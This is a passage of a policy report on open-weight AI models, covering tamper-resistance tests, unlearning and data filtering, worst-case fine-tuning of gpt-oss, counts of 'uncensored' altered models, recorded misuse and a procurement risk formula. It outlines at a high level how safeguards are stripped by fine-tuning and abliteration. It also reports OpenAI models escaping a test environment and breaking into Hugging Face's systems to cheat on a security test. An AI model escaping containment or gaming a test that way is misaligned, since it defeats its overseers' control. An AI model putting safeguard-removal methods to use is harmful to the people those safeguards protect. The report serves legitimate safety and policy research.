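*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit excluded attacks that damaged a model so badly that it would be of little use to a criminal. Without the limit, one attack on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B cut the model's accuracy on that test from 59 to 18 percent.

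The 21 models had up to 8 billion weights, and five of them had extra defences. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings per kind. The most harmful version of every model scored above 0.74. Smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size offered no protection. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores.

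The result of a tampering experiment can depend on the attack budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences against a weak attack, which was short and used mostly harmless data, and then tried a full attack. The table compares the tuned defences with the same defences at their default settings.

| Defence and model | Weak attack, default defence | Weak attack, tuned defence | Full attack, default or tuned defence |
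|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| TAR-V, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

A tester who had stopped at the weak attack would have called the tuned Booster a near-complete success on Qwen3-8B.

The tester's skill matters as much. Inventors of defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but they have little reason to search hard for attacks that break their own methods. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Each step adjusts the weights once, based on a small batch of examples.

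The same defence can also look weak or strong depending on which harmful task is tested. A model that can already write an insulting message needs very little training to stop refusing to do so. Training takes longer when the task requires specialised knowledge of virology that the model lacks, because it has to learn the material.

### Refusals, unlearning and simulated attacks

Refusal training, in which the developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals, leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites work that describes this training as a "wrapper" around existing abilities. Further training can remove the wrapper without teaching the model anything new.

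Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. The developer collects texts on the dangerous subject and on subjects the model should still know, then trains the model so that its internal calculations become scrambled on the dangerous texts and stay the same on the others. Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, redirects the calculations on dangerous texts away from their original path.

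Knowledge targeted by unlearning is usually still recoverable, even when the model seems to have lost it completely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. They call the technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature".

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method, TAR, in 2024. The developer simulates an attack during training, measures how much harmful ability the attack recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less. In simplified form, the training tries to minimise:

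loss of ordinary ability + λ × harmful ability after a simulated attack

The number λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer is willing to give up for resistance. One weakness is that the model learns to withstand only the kinds of attack in the simulation.

Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues questioned how durable such safeguards are. Their work and a later study found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues found much the same in 2026. TAR lowered a Llama model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack the model scored only about 18 percent on the general test, compared with 45 percent for the undefended version. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. Few agencies would accept that loss of ability for such a small reduction in harmfulness.

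### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list drawn from 24,453 scientific papers on biology with possible weapons uses. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training data.
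2. A small language model read the remaining documents and judged whether they were really about the dangerous subjects. The harmless ones went back in.

The second stage reduced false alarms, such as a news article that mentions pathogens. The strictest version of the filter skipped this stage and discarded every document the first stage flagged. Even with both stages, filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

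O'Brien and colleagues then trained each model on 550 billion tokens and tested it with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A model could answer 46 percent of the original questions correctly by always choosing the longest option, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and made a second version in which the model never saw the options together.

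On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but on unrelated subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

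Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the dangerous biology knowledge they lacked. This helps a ministry, which can adapt a filtered model to its own files without accidentally adding that knowledge.

It is much less clear whether 10,000 steps is a serious obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. It used less than 0.1 percent as many tokens as the original training. An attacker could also collect far more text than the researchers used. The strict filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage, or roughly 40 billion tokens if they were of average length, though many of those documents were harmless.

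O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing needed for tampering is cheap, but suggest that good data may be the real obstacle, since WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. This argument is plausible for knowledge that experts have never published, but weaker for published papers, which stay available after a developer has filtered them from the training data. A single leak would also make a data set free for everyone.

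The experiment has other limits. The models were small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained to hold a conversation. One attack on the filtered models' internal calculations raised their scores on the multiple-choice version of the test, possibly by making them better at guessing. The test also measures factual knowledge, and making a weapon takes much more than that.

### What filtering fails to stop

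Filtered models can still use information in text they are given. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the supplied text, but fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every defence in the study.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model may add little. But a model can also search through hundreds of papers, combine them and explain them to a beginner. A model trained on filtered data might do this badly because it lacks the background to choose searches and judge sources, just as human beginners search less effectively than experts. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. That is one of the most important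 gaps in the evidence, because filtering is worth much less if a search tool makes up for the missing knowledge.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Models trained on data without toxic text can still produce insults, and are sometimes easier to trick into doing so. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on such facts. If so, filtering can help against biological weapons but not against harassment. Filtering is harder still to apply to computer security, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

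The team also trained models on false information about the dangerous subjects, aiming to make them misinformed rather than just ignorant. This often raised the models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because the false documents still taught them the vocabulary.

### Filtering single words, and other work from 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, so that one dangerous paragraph would not mean losing the rest of the document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and they replaced those tokens with a blank marker during training.

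The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. With individual tokens filtered out of its training data, the largest model learned only as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With whole documents filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The models trained on token-filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects.

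The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned during its original training, so an attacker doesn't need 7,000 times the computing to restore that knowledge. Token filtering still had a large advantage over unlearning. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much text as a model with unlearning to catch up with the unfiltered one.

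Filtering kept more medical knowledge out of the larger models, but attackers also needed less retraining, as a share of the original training, to restore it. As model size increased, resistance fell faster for unlearning than for filtering, so filtering's relative advantage grew. The largest model in the study is much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights, so the trend may not continue to that size.

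Removing a subject from a model's training data need not stop a developer from teaching the model to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, models with medical tokens removed from their training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. Models whose data was filtered by document did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

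*DETER* (November 2026) examines whether a developer can use the discarded data during training to make the model harder to retrain on the same subject. The paper also tunes its attacks to each model, because earlier work found that other defences were much less durable than claimed when the attacks were better tuned.

Developers already filter training data for models that work with genes and proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on such genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. This shows that the filtering is reversible, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much the filtering had limited those abilities.

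### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had expert staff, good training software, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This budget is about 10,000 times the rental cost of the attack in the "Deep Ignorance" experiment.

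The researchers reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming the model's other abilities. They then trained versions for biology and for computer security, and compared them mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the others. It beat the human expert baseline on long written answers about biological threats but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four other tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web search.

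In computer security, the extra training barely improved the model's performance. The model scored below o3 on professional-level puzzles and solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or stopping too early.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. They did not give other models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

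This is a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting refusals. But OpenAI tested its own product and set its own threshold, and the comparison with o3 covers only ability, not the monitoring that protects a closed model. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may have underestimated the model's full potential, including limited data, simple tools, and not trying to restore the filtered documents.

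Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web search, and relatively little came from the specialised training. An attacker with much less money might therefore achieve most of that gain. The $1 million budget makes the test more cautious, but it doesn't mean that only attackers with $1 million are dangerous.

The gpt-oss tests also seem to contradict the "Deep Ignorance" results. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved several other biology data sets, yet gpt-oss had about as much biology knowledge as o4-mini, a similar model trained without the halving. The likely explanation is that halving a large collection of papers leaves most of the important facts in it, because papers repeat each other.

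### What governments have tested

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties include testing American and foreign systems for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and looking for hidden malicious behaviour.

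The published work of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on open-weight models has concentrated on Chinese ones. NIST announced that an early evaluation found DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated Moonshot's model the most capable from a Chinese company when it appeared in November 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* followed in May 2026. According to NIST's list, the center has also assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and its newest work on an open-weight model covers GLM-5.3, released in August.

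Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports a gap twice as large as Mozilla's estimate of the general gap between open and closed models. The NIST center that ran the evaluation has a mandate to promote American dominance in AI standards, and the commerce secretary used its first DeepSeek report to declare that "American AI dominates". The center's measurements may still be sound, but an estimate from a body with no stake in the outcome would be more convincing.

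Even the longer estimate, a lag of eight months, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, evaluated in April 2026, level with the best closed models of August 2025. By July 2025, OpenAI had already begun to treat one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High risk in biology as a precaution. Overall scores don't prove that the DeepSeek model is equally capable in biology. But the reassuring result for gpt-oss depended on its staying below o3, so it can't be assumed to hold for newer open models.

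According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the ranking of DeepSeek V4 Pro combined nine public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. Such a ranking measures what a model can do as released, but not how much more dangerous it would become if someone spent $100 or $1 million tampering with it, which is the more important question for open weights.

Two newer American efforts could come closer to answering that question. TRAINS, a federal group that draws on departments including defence, energy and homeland security, will test upcoming models but has not disclosed its benchmarks. NIST is seeking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't, so it can detect whether a model that scores well on a biology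 quiz also helps a beginner.

### From the laboratory to real attackers

A successful attack on a safeguard is stronger evidence than a failed one. If testers defeat a safeguard for $100, anyone with similar skill and the same budget can probably do it too, whereas a failed attempt shows only that the testers' own methods were not enough.

Average cost is also a poor guide to how many people could misuse a model, because tampering needs to succeed only once. If removing a safeguard costs $1 million and the attacker shares the altered weights with 1,000 others, the cost per user is about $1,000, and those users need no skill in training models. Altered models already circulate, so this concern is realistic. High tamper resistance helps most against attackers who want to keep their work secret, such as a small group planning an attack.

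Laboratory tests can also overstate the danger. Hossain and colleagues gave their attackers 40 tries per method and kept the worst result, while a careless attacker might stop after one poor attempt. None of these tests can show how many people want to cause such harm, or whether they would choose an open-weight model over a closed one they can trick.

These results suggest that the share of harm that safeguards prevent (s in the earlier arithmetic) is near zero for refusals against a determined attacker. Filtering probably gives a higher value for specialised scientific knowledge, but nobody has measured it for a frontier model with web search. Using a single value of s for all misuse would be misleading.

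### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas. They put data filtering first, which is unsurprising because Casper and O'Brien also led the "Deep Ignorance" experiment, but they are frank about filtering's weaknesses.

| Area | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter many languages, images and much larger collections; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
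| Tamper-resistant training | Unlearning that survives retraining; teaching a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; stopping a model from using harmful information that it looks up |
| Tampering tests | Reliable common benchmarks; which changes to include in a worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Protecting the withheld part of a model that runs partly on the developer's servers; making such a service fast and cheap enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
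| Tracing | Watermarks that survive modification; working out which model another one came from; proving how a developer trained a model |

Staged release would let a developer watch how people use a model before giving up control of it. In one version, users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps a few layers on its own servers. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't know how much harder this becomes as the developer withholds more of them.

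Tracing could help investigators identify the model behind an incident, though it would not prevent tampering. Existing watermarks often disappear when someone fine-tunes a model, compresses it or merges it with another. Checking every pair of models on a large hosting site would take millions of comparisons, and users upload more models every day.

The lack of reporting may be the easiest problem to fix. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a few sentences. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Some developers may have used these methods without saying so, but a buyer comparing the ten families would have found tampering tests for only one, gpt-oss.

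## Recorded misuse of open-weight models

Laboratory tests show how cheaply people can remove a model's safeguards, but not how many people do so or how they use the altered models. Researchers have found thousands of altered open-weight models on public websites, but have rarely traced a crime to a particular one. The strongest evidence of harm concerns child sexual abuse imagery.

### How many altered models are public

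Most counts of altered models come from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Publishers usually advertise these models with words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration means finding the pattern in a model's internal calculations that leads to refusals and editing the weights to suppress it. Researchers can find altered models by searching for such words, but they miss any that aren't labeled.

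10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of altered models. The company searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 prolific publishers. A language model sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30 percent as false hits. That left 12,360 entries from January 2024 to early March 2026, but only 3,471 were original altered models. Most of the others were compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

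Publishers added about 89 original altered models a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The main cause was Heretic, a free program that alters a model with a single command. The number of abliterated models listed on Hugging Face also rose, from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

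Other studies used broader definitions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 entries by September 2025, but the search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models with unaltered safeguards. The label is usually accurate, though. Twenty of the altered models complied with an average of 80 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 percent for unaltered models.

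In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used models' links to other models and to training data to infer that 11,598 models lacked safeguards. They checked 84 of these at random, and all 84 lacked safeguards. But the count includes models that never had any, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral itself released without moderation. It is the most downloaded model on the list, with more than 19 million downloads.

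Most altered models are far from the frontier. In 10a Labs' data, 41 percent had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a good laptop. They are also hard to withdraw. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the study, but 10a Labs reports that copies still circulate.

### Why downloads do not measure harm

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of altered models, with figures missing for about a tenth of the entries. By comparison, a single unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Models from five accounts made up 61 percent of the downloads of altered models.

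Download counts can overstate or understate the number of people using a model. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, which inflates the counts, especially for small models, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models. But a company can also download a model once and use it to serve thousands of customers.

Most users of altered models are probably not criminals. Some use them to write fiction or test computer security, and others are tired of models that refuse harmless questions. A researcher told NPR that police could use such models to simulate terrorist attacks.

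The programs people build with the models are slightly better evidence. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and classified 411 of them (25 percent) as explicitly malicious. This broad category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine programs were dedicated malware generators. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in total, an average of about seven each, so most of them probably had few users.

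New programs of this kind began to multiply in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Ollama, a tool that lets people install a model with one command. How easily people can run an altered model therefore seems to matter more than how many versions exist.

### Cybercrime, fraud and terrorism

Lin and colleagues looked for commercial services built on models without safeguards. They identified 52 among 188 web-based AI applications, including services for erotic role-play and help with hacking. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, where experienced users taught others to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. The identification of the models is fairly firm because the researchers matched the applications to named models, but they did not link those models to particular attacks or victims.

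Operators of these applications were violating the licences of at least a quarter of the open models they used. This supports the earlier suspicion that licence restrictions on use do little to stop people who intend harm.

The evidence on fraud is weaker. The AI security company Alice found a forum user who wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another who recommended Heretic. It is not known which model the first user meant or whether any scam followed. Many frauds using cloned voices and faked videos are well documented, including some in which executives transferred millions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these frauds but rarely distinguishes open from closed tools. It adds that victims often stay silent out of embarrassment.

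The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation, recorded a post in a pro-ISIS chat room by someone who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack in the United States. The post is weak evidence because the person is anonymous and the model is unnamed.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 as realistic depictions of abuse, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF warns in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that this total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. A 260-fold increase is hard to explain by those factors alone, and the charity notes that open-source video models became much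 more available in 2025. It considers its count partial and the true amount probably much larger, according to Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026).

Casper and colleagues write that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material, citing the IWF and others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) repeated this in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, but Casper co-wrote that update, so the two statements are not independent. Both identify only a type of tool, and the IWF's yearly totals do not show which model produced each image.

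This is the clearest recorded harm from open weights. It has limited relevance to government purchasing because the offenders use image and video generators, but a ministry that wants an assistant for letters and files needs a language model.

Adults are victims too. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Victims usually can't tell which model the perpetrator used.

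### Influence operations

State-linked groups have used AI to write and illustrate covert political campaigns. The confirmed examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* come from technology companies and public agencies. One company described a group of accounts that had tried to use its own models for a covert operation. The report's overview of these threats does not name an open-weight model.

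That absence is weak evidence that such groups avoid open weights, because a group that runs a model on its own machines has no account for a provider to notice. Tse and colleagues point out that such a group can also leave out watermarks, the hidden signals that a hosted service can add to its model's output.

### Closed models and the bias in the records

People misuse closed models as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in a computer intrusion, with humans stepping in only for critical decisions. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study that shares some authors with *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found criminal services built on both open and closed models. OpenAI's closed Davinci models were better at writing malicious code and phishing messages than the two open models in the comparison. NPR also notes that people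 have planned mass violence using popular chatbots that have safeguards.

Incident reports can't show which kind of model people misuse more, because the two leave different traces.

| Trace | Closed model | Open weights on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | The provider can log and search them | Stay on the user's machine |
| Identity of the user | Account and often payment details | The developer needs none |
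| Altered version | Outsiders rarely have one to share | Visible if someone publishes it |
| Finished image or message | Visible if someone finds it, perhaps with a watermark | Visible if someone finds it, usually without one |

The bias makes open-weight misuse look rarer than it is relative to closed-model misuse. Suppose people misuse each kind of model 1,000 times. If providers detect and publish 20 percent of the closed cases, and 1 percent of the open cases become known through arrests or forum posts, the records will contain 200 closed cases and 10 open ones. A reader would conclude that closed models were 20 times as dangerous, even though people misused both kinds equally often.

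The direction of other distortions is harder to determine. Providers decide which cases to publish and may withhold embarrassing ones. Popular closed services have so many users that they would produce more misuse even if users of open and closed models were equally likely to offend. Altered open models are easy to count on a public site, but there is no way to count the private methods people use to get past a closed model's safeguards.

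SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 privately run model servers exposed to the internet in 130 countries, outside the monitoring that providers normally apply. Nearly half could run code or operate other software. Strangers may be able to use an exposed server, which creates an opportunity for misuse, but these findings do not show that anyone has misused one.

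Incident reports are less biased for sexual abuse imagery, because investigators find the images themselves, whatever tool produced them. Altered open-weight models are also most prominent in this category, which suggests that their share of other crimes is larger than the reports imply. However, these offenders may have more reason than other criminals to use open models, because closed image services have strict filters.

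### The marginal-risk argument and the reply

Some argue that releasing another open-weight model adds little risk, because a scammer can already write an e-mail by hand, trick a closed chatbot, or use an altered model on a laptop. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and respond as they improved.

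The cybercrime evidence up to early 2026 mostly fits this argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and that its effect on overall damage remained uncertain.

The main reply is that the comparison changes as models improve. NPR reported in May 2026 that the most advanced closed models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were becoming good at writing code to exploit security flaws. If open models are four to eight months behind, they would reach that level between September 2026 and January 2027. An assessment from 2024 provides little evidence about the effects of releasing open models that capable.

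Z.AI's delay in releasing the full weights of GLM-5.3 suggests it thought the model might add risk. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that the company cited dual-use risks and let vetted security partners test the model first. It published the full weights only after safety evaluations.

How much risk a release appears to add also depends on the baseline. If five developers plan to release equally capable models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little because the other four will be available anyway, but the five together may add a great deal. Small increases from successive releases also compound. If each of ten releases raises the expected harm by 5 percent, the total rises by 63 percent. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, so even the increase from a single release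 is usually a guess.

Past incidents are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. If open-weight models had a 20 percent chance each year of contributing to a catastrophic attack, there would still be a 51 percent chance that three years would pass without one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise states that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That absence is not evidence of danger either. Uplift studies would be more informative than waiting for an incident.

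The marginal-risk argument is therefore convincing for simple scams and for small language models, since thousands of altered versions already exist, but much less convincing for a release that adds a new ability. The IWF's video figures are the best recorded evidence of this, because offenders already had image generators in 2024 and the number of videos still rose sharply once better video tools were available.

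### Links to government purchases and funding

None of the cases above has a known link to a government purchase, a government-funded model or a model published by a public body. This is only weak evidence that no such cases exist, because it does not rest on a dedicated search of court records, police reports or procurement data. The studies of altered models were not designed to find such cases either. 10a Labs, for example, sorted models by family and country of origin, not by funder.

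Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned an altered version of Mistral Small. Others made 73 copies of it, and 77 programs on GitHub use either this model or Venice's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT. Mistral also supplies the French state, which runs a later version of Mistral Small on Albert and has tested Mistral's closed models. The state's agreement to test those models can't have caused Mistral to release the version Venice used, which was published in January 2025, ten months before the agreement.

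Altered copies of publicly funded models probably exist as well. About 1 percent of the altered models in 10a Labs' data derive from models made outside the main Western and Chinese companies, in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. The best-known open models from the Emirates, the Falcon family, come from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi. 10a Labs does not name the original models, and an altered copy is not in itself a recorded harm.

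To connect a mandate with a crime, an investigator would have to identify the model the criminal used and show that public demand had led its developer to publish it. Except in cases involving abuse imagery, investigators seldom identify even the type of model.

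## How public purchasing could raise or lower misuse risk

No recorded crime has a known link to a government's purchase of an open-weight model, so any estimate of how purchasing affects misuse rests on reasoning about causes. A government could add to misuse in five ways:

- running a model that is already public;
- creating demand that leads a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed;
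- paying for a new open model;
- publishing a model that a public body has fine-tuned;
- becoming so dependent on open weights that it hesitates to restrict a dangerous release.

Running a public model adds almost no misuse risk. The evidence for the other four is uneven. A government's purchasing terms could offset some of the risk.

### A formula for the added risk

For a single model, the added risk is roughly:

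added risk = change in the chance of release × marginal harm × share that safeguards fail to stop

This is the calculation from the first section, with one term combining the rule's effect on purchases and the effect of those purchases on releases. The marginal harm is the harm the model would add if it had no safeguards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mandate raises the chance that a developer publishes its next model from 60 to 65 percent. Without safeguards, misuse of the model would cause $300 million of damage a year, but an equally capable open model would appear four months later anyway, so publishing this one would add $100 million of damage. Safeguards would prevent 10 percent of that.

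(0.65 − 0.60) × $100 million × 0.90 = $4.5 million

Without the mandate, the expected harm would have been $54 million, so the mandate raises it by about 8 percent.

The marginal harm matters most, because its plausible values differ by a factor of thousands. If the model also added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the marginal harm would be $1.1 billion and the mandate would add about $50 million. The marginal harm would be negative for a model that helps defenders more than attackers. The formula leaves out other possible effects of a mandate, such as bringing a release forward or leading a developer to publish a larger version.

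The table applies the formula to all five routes, again with invented numbers. The last row uses an assumed 30 percent chance that a government would block a very dangerous release, which dependence lowers to 25 percent.

| Route | Chance of release | Marginal harm | Share safeguards fail to stop | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a public model | Unchanged | Any | Any | About zero |
| Demand that leads to a release | 60% to 65% | $100m | 90% | $4.5m |
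| Public funding, far from the frontier | 0% to 90% | $1m | 90% | $0.8m |
| Public funding, near the frontier | 0% to 50% | $100m | 90% | $45m |
| Publishing a fine-tuned office model | 0% to 100% | $0.1m | 100% | $0.1m |
| Dependence that weakens restrictions | 70% to 75% | $1.1bn | 90% | $50m |

If these inputs are roughly right, a purchasing preference is a smaller concern than a public programme that produces a near-frontier model, or a government that has become afraid to restrict one.

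### The evidence for each route

When the French state runs gpt-oss-120b on Albert, criminals gain nothing, because anyone could already download the model. The remaining risks come from the deployment itself, where an official may misuse the assistant or a badly configured server may let outsiders in.

Running a public model can also reduce harm, for instance by helping a government security team investigate an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a security test. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware to go through more than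 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

The evidence that government demand leads to new releases is weak. No developer is known to have published a frontier model because agencies promised to buy it, and an "obligation to encourage", as CNLL describes Europe's proposed rule, gives a developer little reason to change its plans. But demand in general does matter. Zixuan Li, director of product at the Chinese developer Z.AI, has said that it is "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Governments are prestigious users, so their business could help a developer that wants acceptance abroad. However, "right now" suggests that the motive may fade once the developer has customers. A rise of five percentage points therefore seems high for a weak preference.

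Public purchasing affects misuse risk most directly when it funds a model like Soofi or Apertus, which would probably not exist otherwise. Those models are too far from the frontier to add much harm. The larger risk would come from a government that pays for an open model to compete with the best, as South Korea is trying to do. Some American politicians want something similar. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) includes a recommendation headed "Build the American Alternative". Two senior House Republicans have also asked President Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. If such a programme succeeded, how much it added to misuse would depend on whether Chinese developers had already published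 an equally capable model.

Most agencies can publish a fine-tuned model with little added risk of misuse. A ministry's letter-writing model might refuse fewer harmful requests than the original, but an attacker can already find thousands of models that refuse nothing. The risk is higher for agencies with specialised data. If a cybersecurity agency published a model trained to find flaws in state software, or a public health laboratory published one trained on its work with viruses, it could give attackers an ability that existing public models lack. In such cases, a rule that software made with public money must be public would raise the risk of misuse.

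Dependence is the hardest route to judge. The House committees compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect a similar delay with AI models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which used Chinese models for jobs such as customer assistance and programming.

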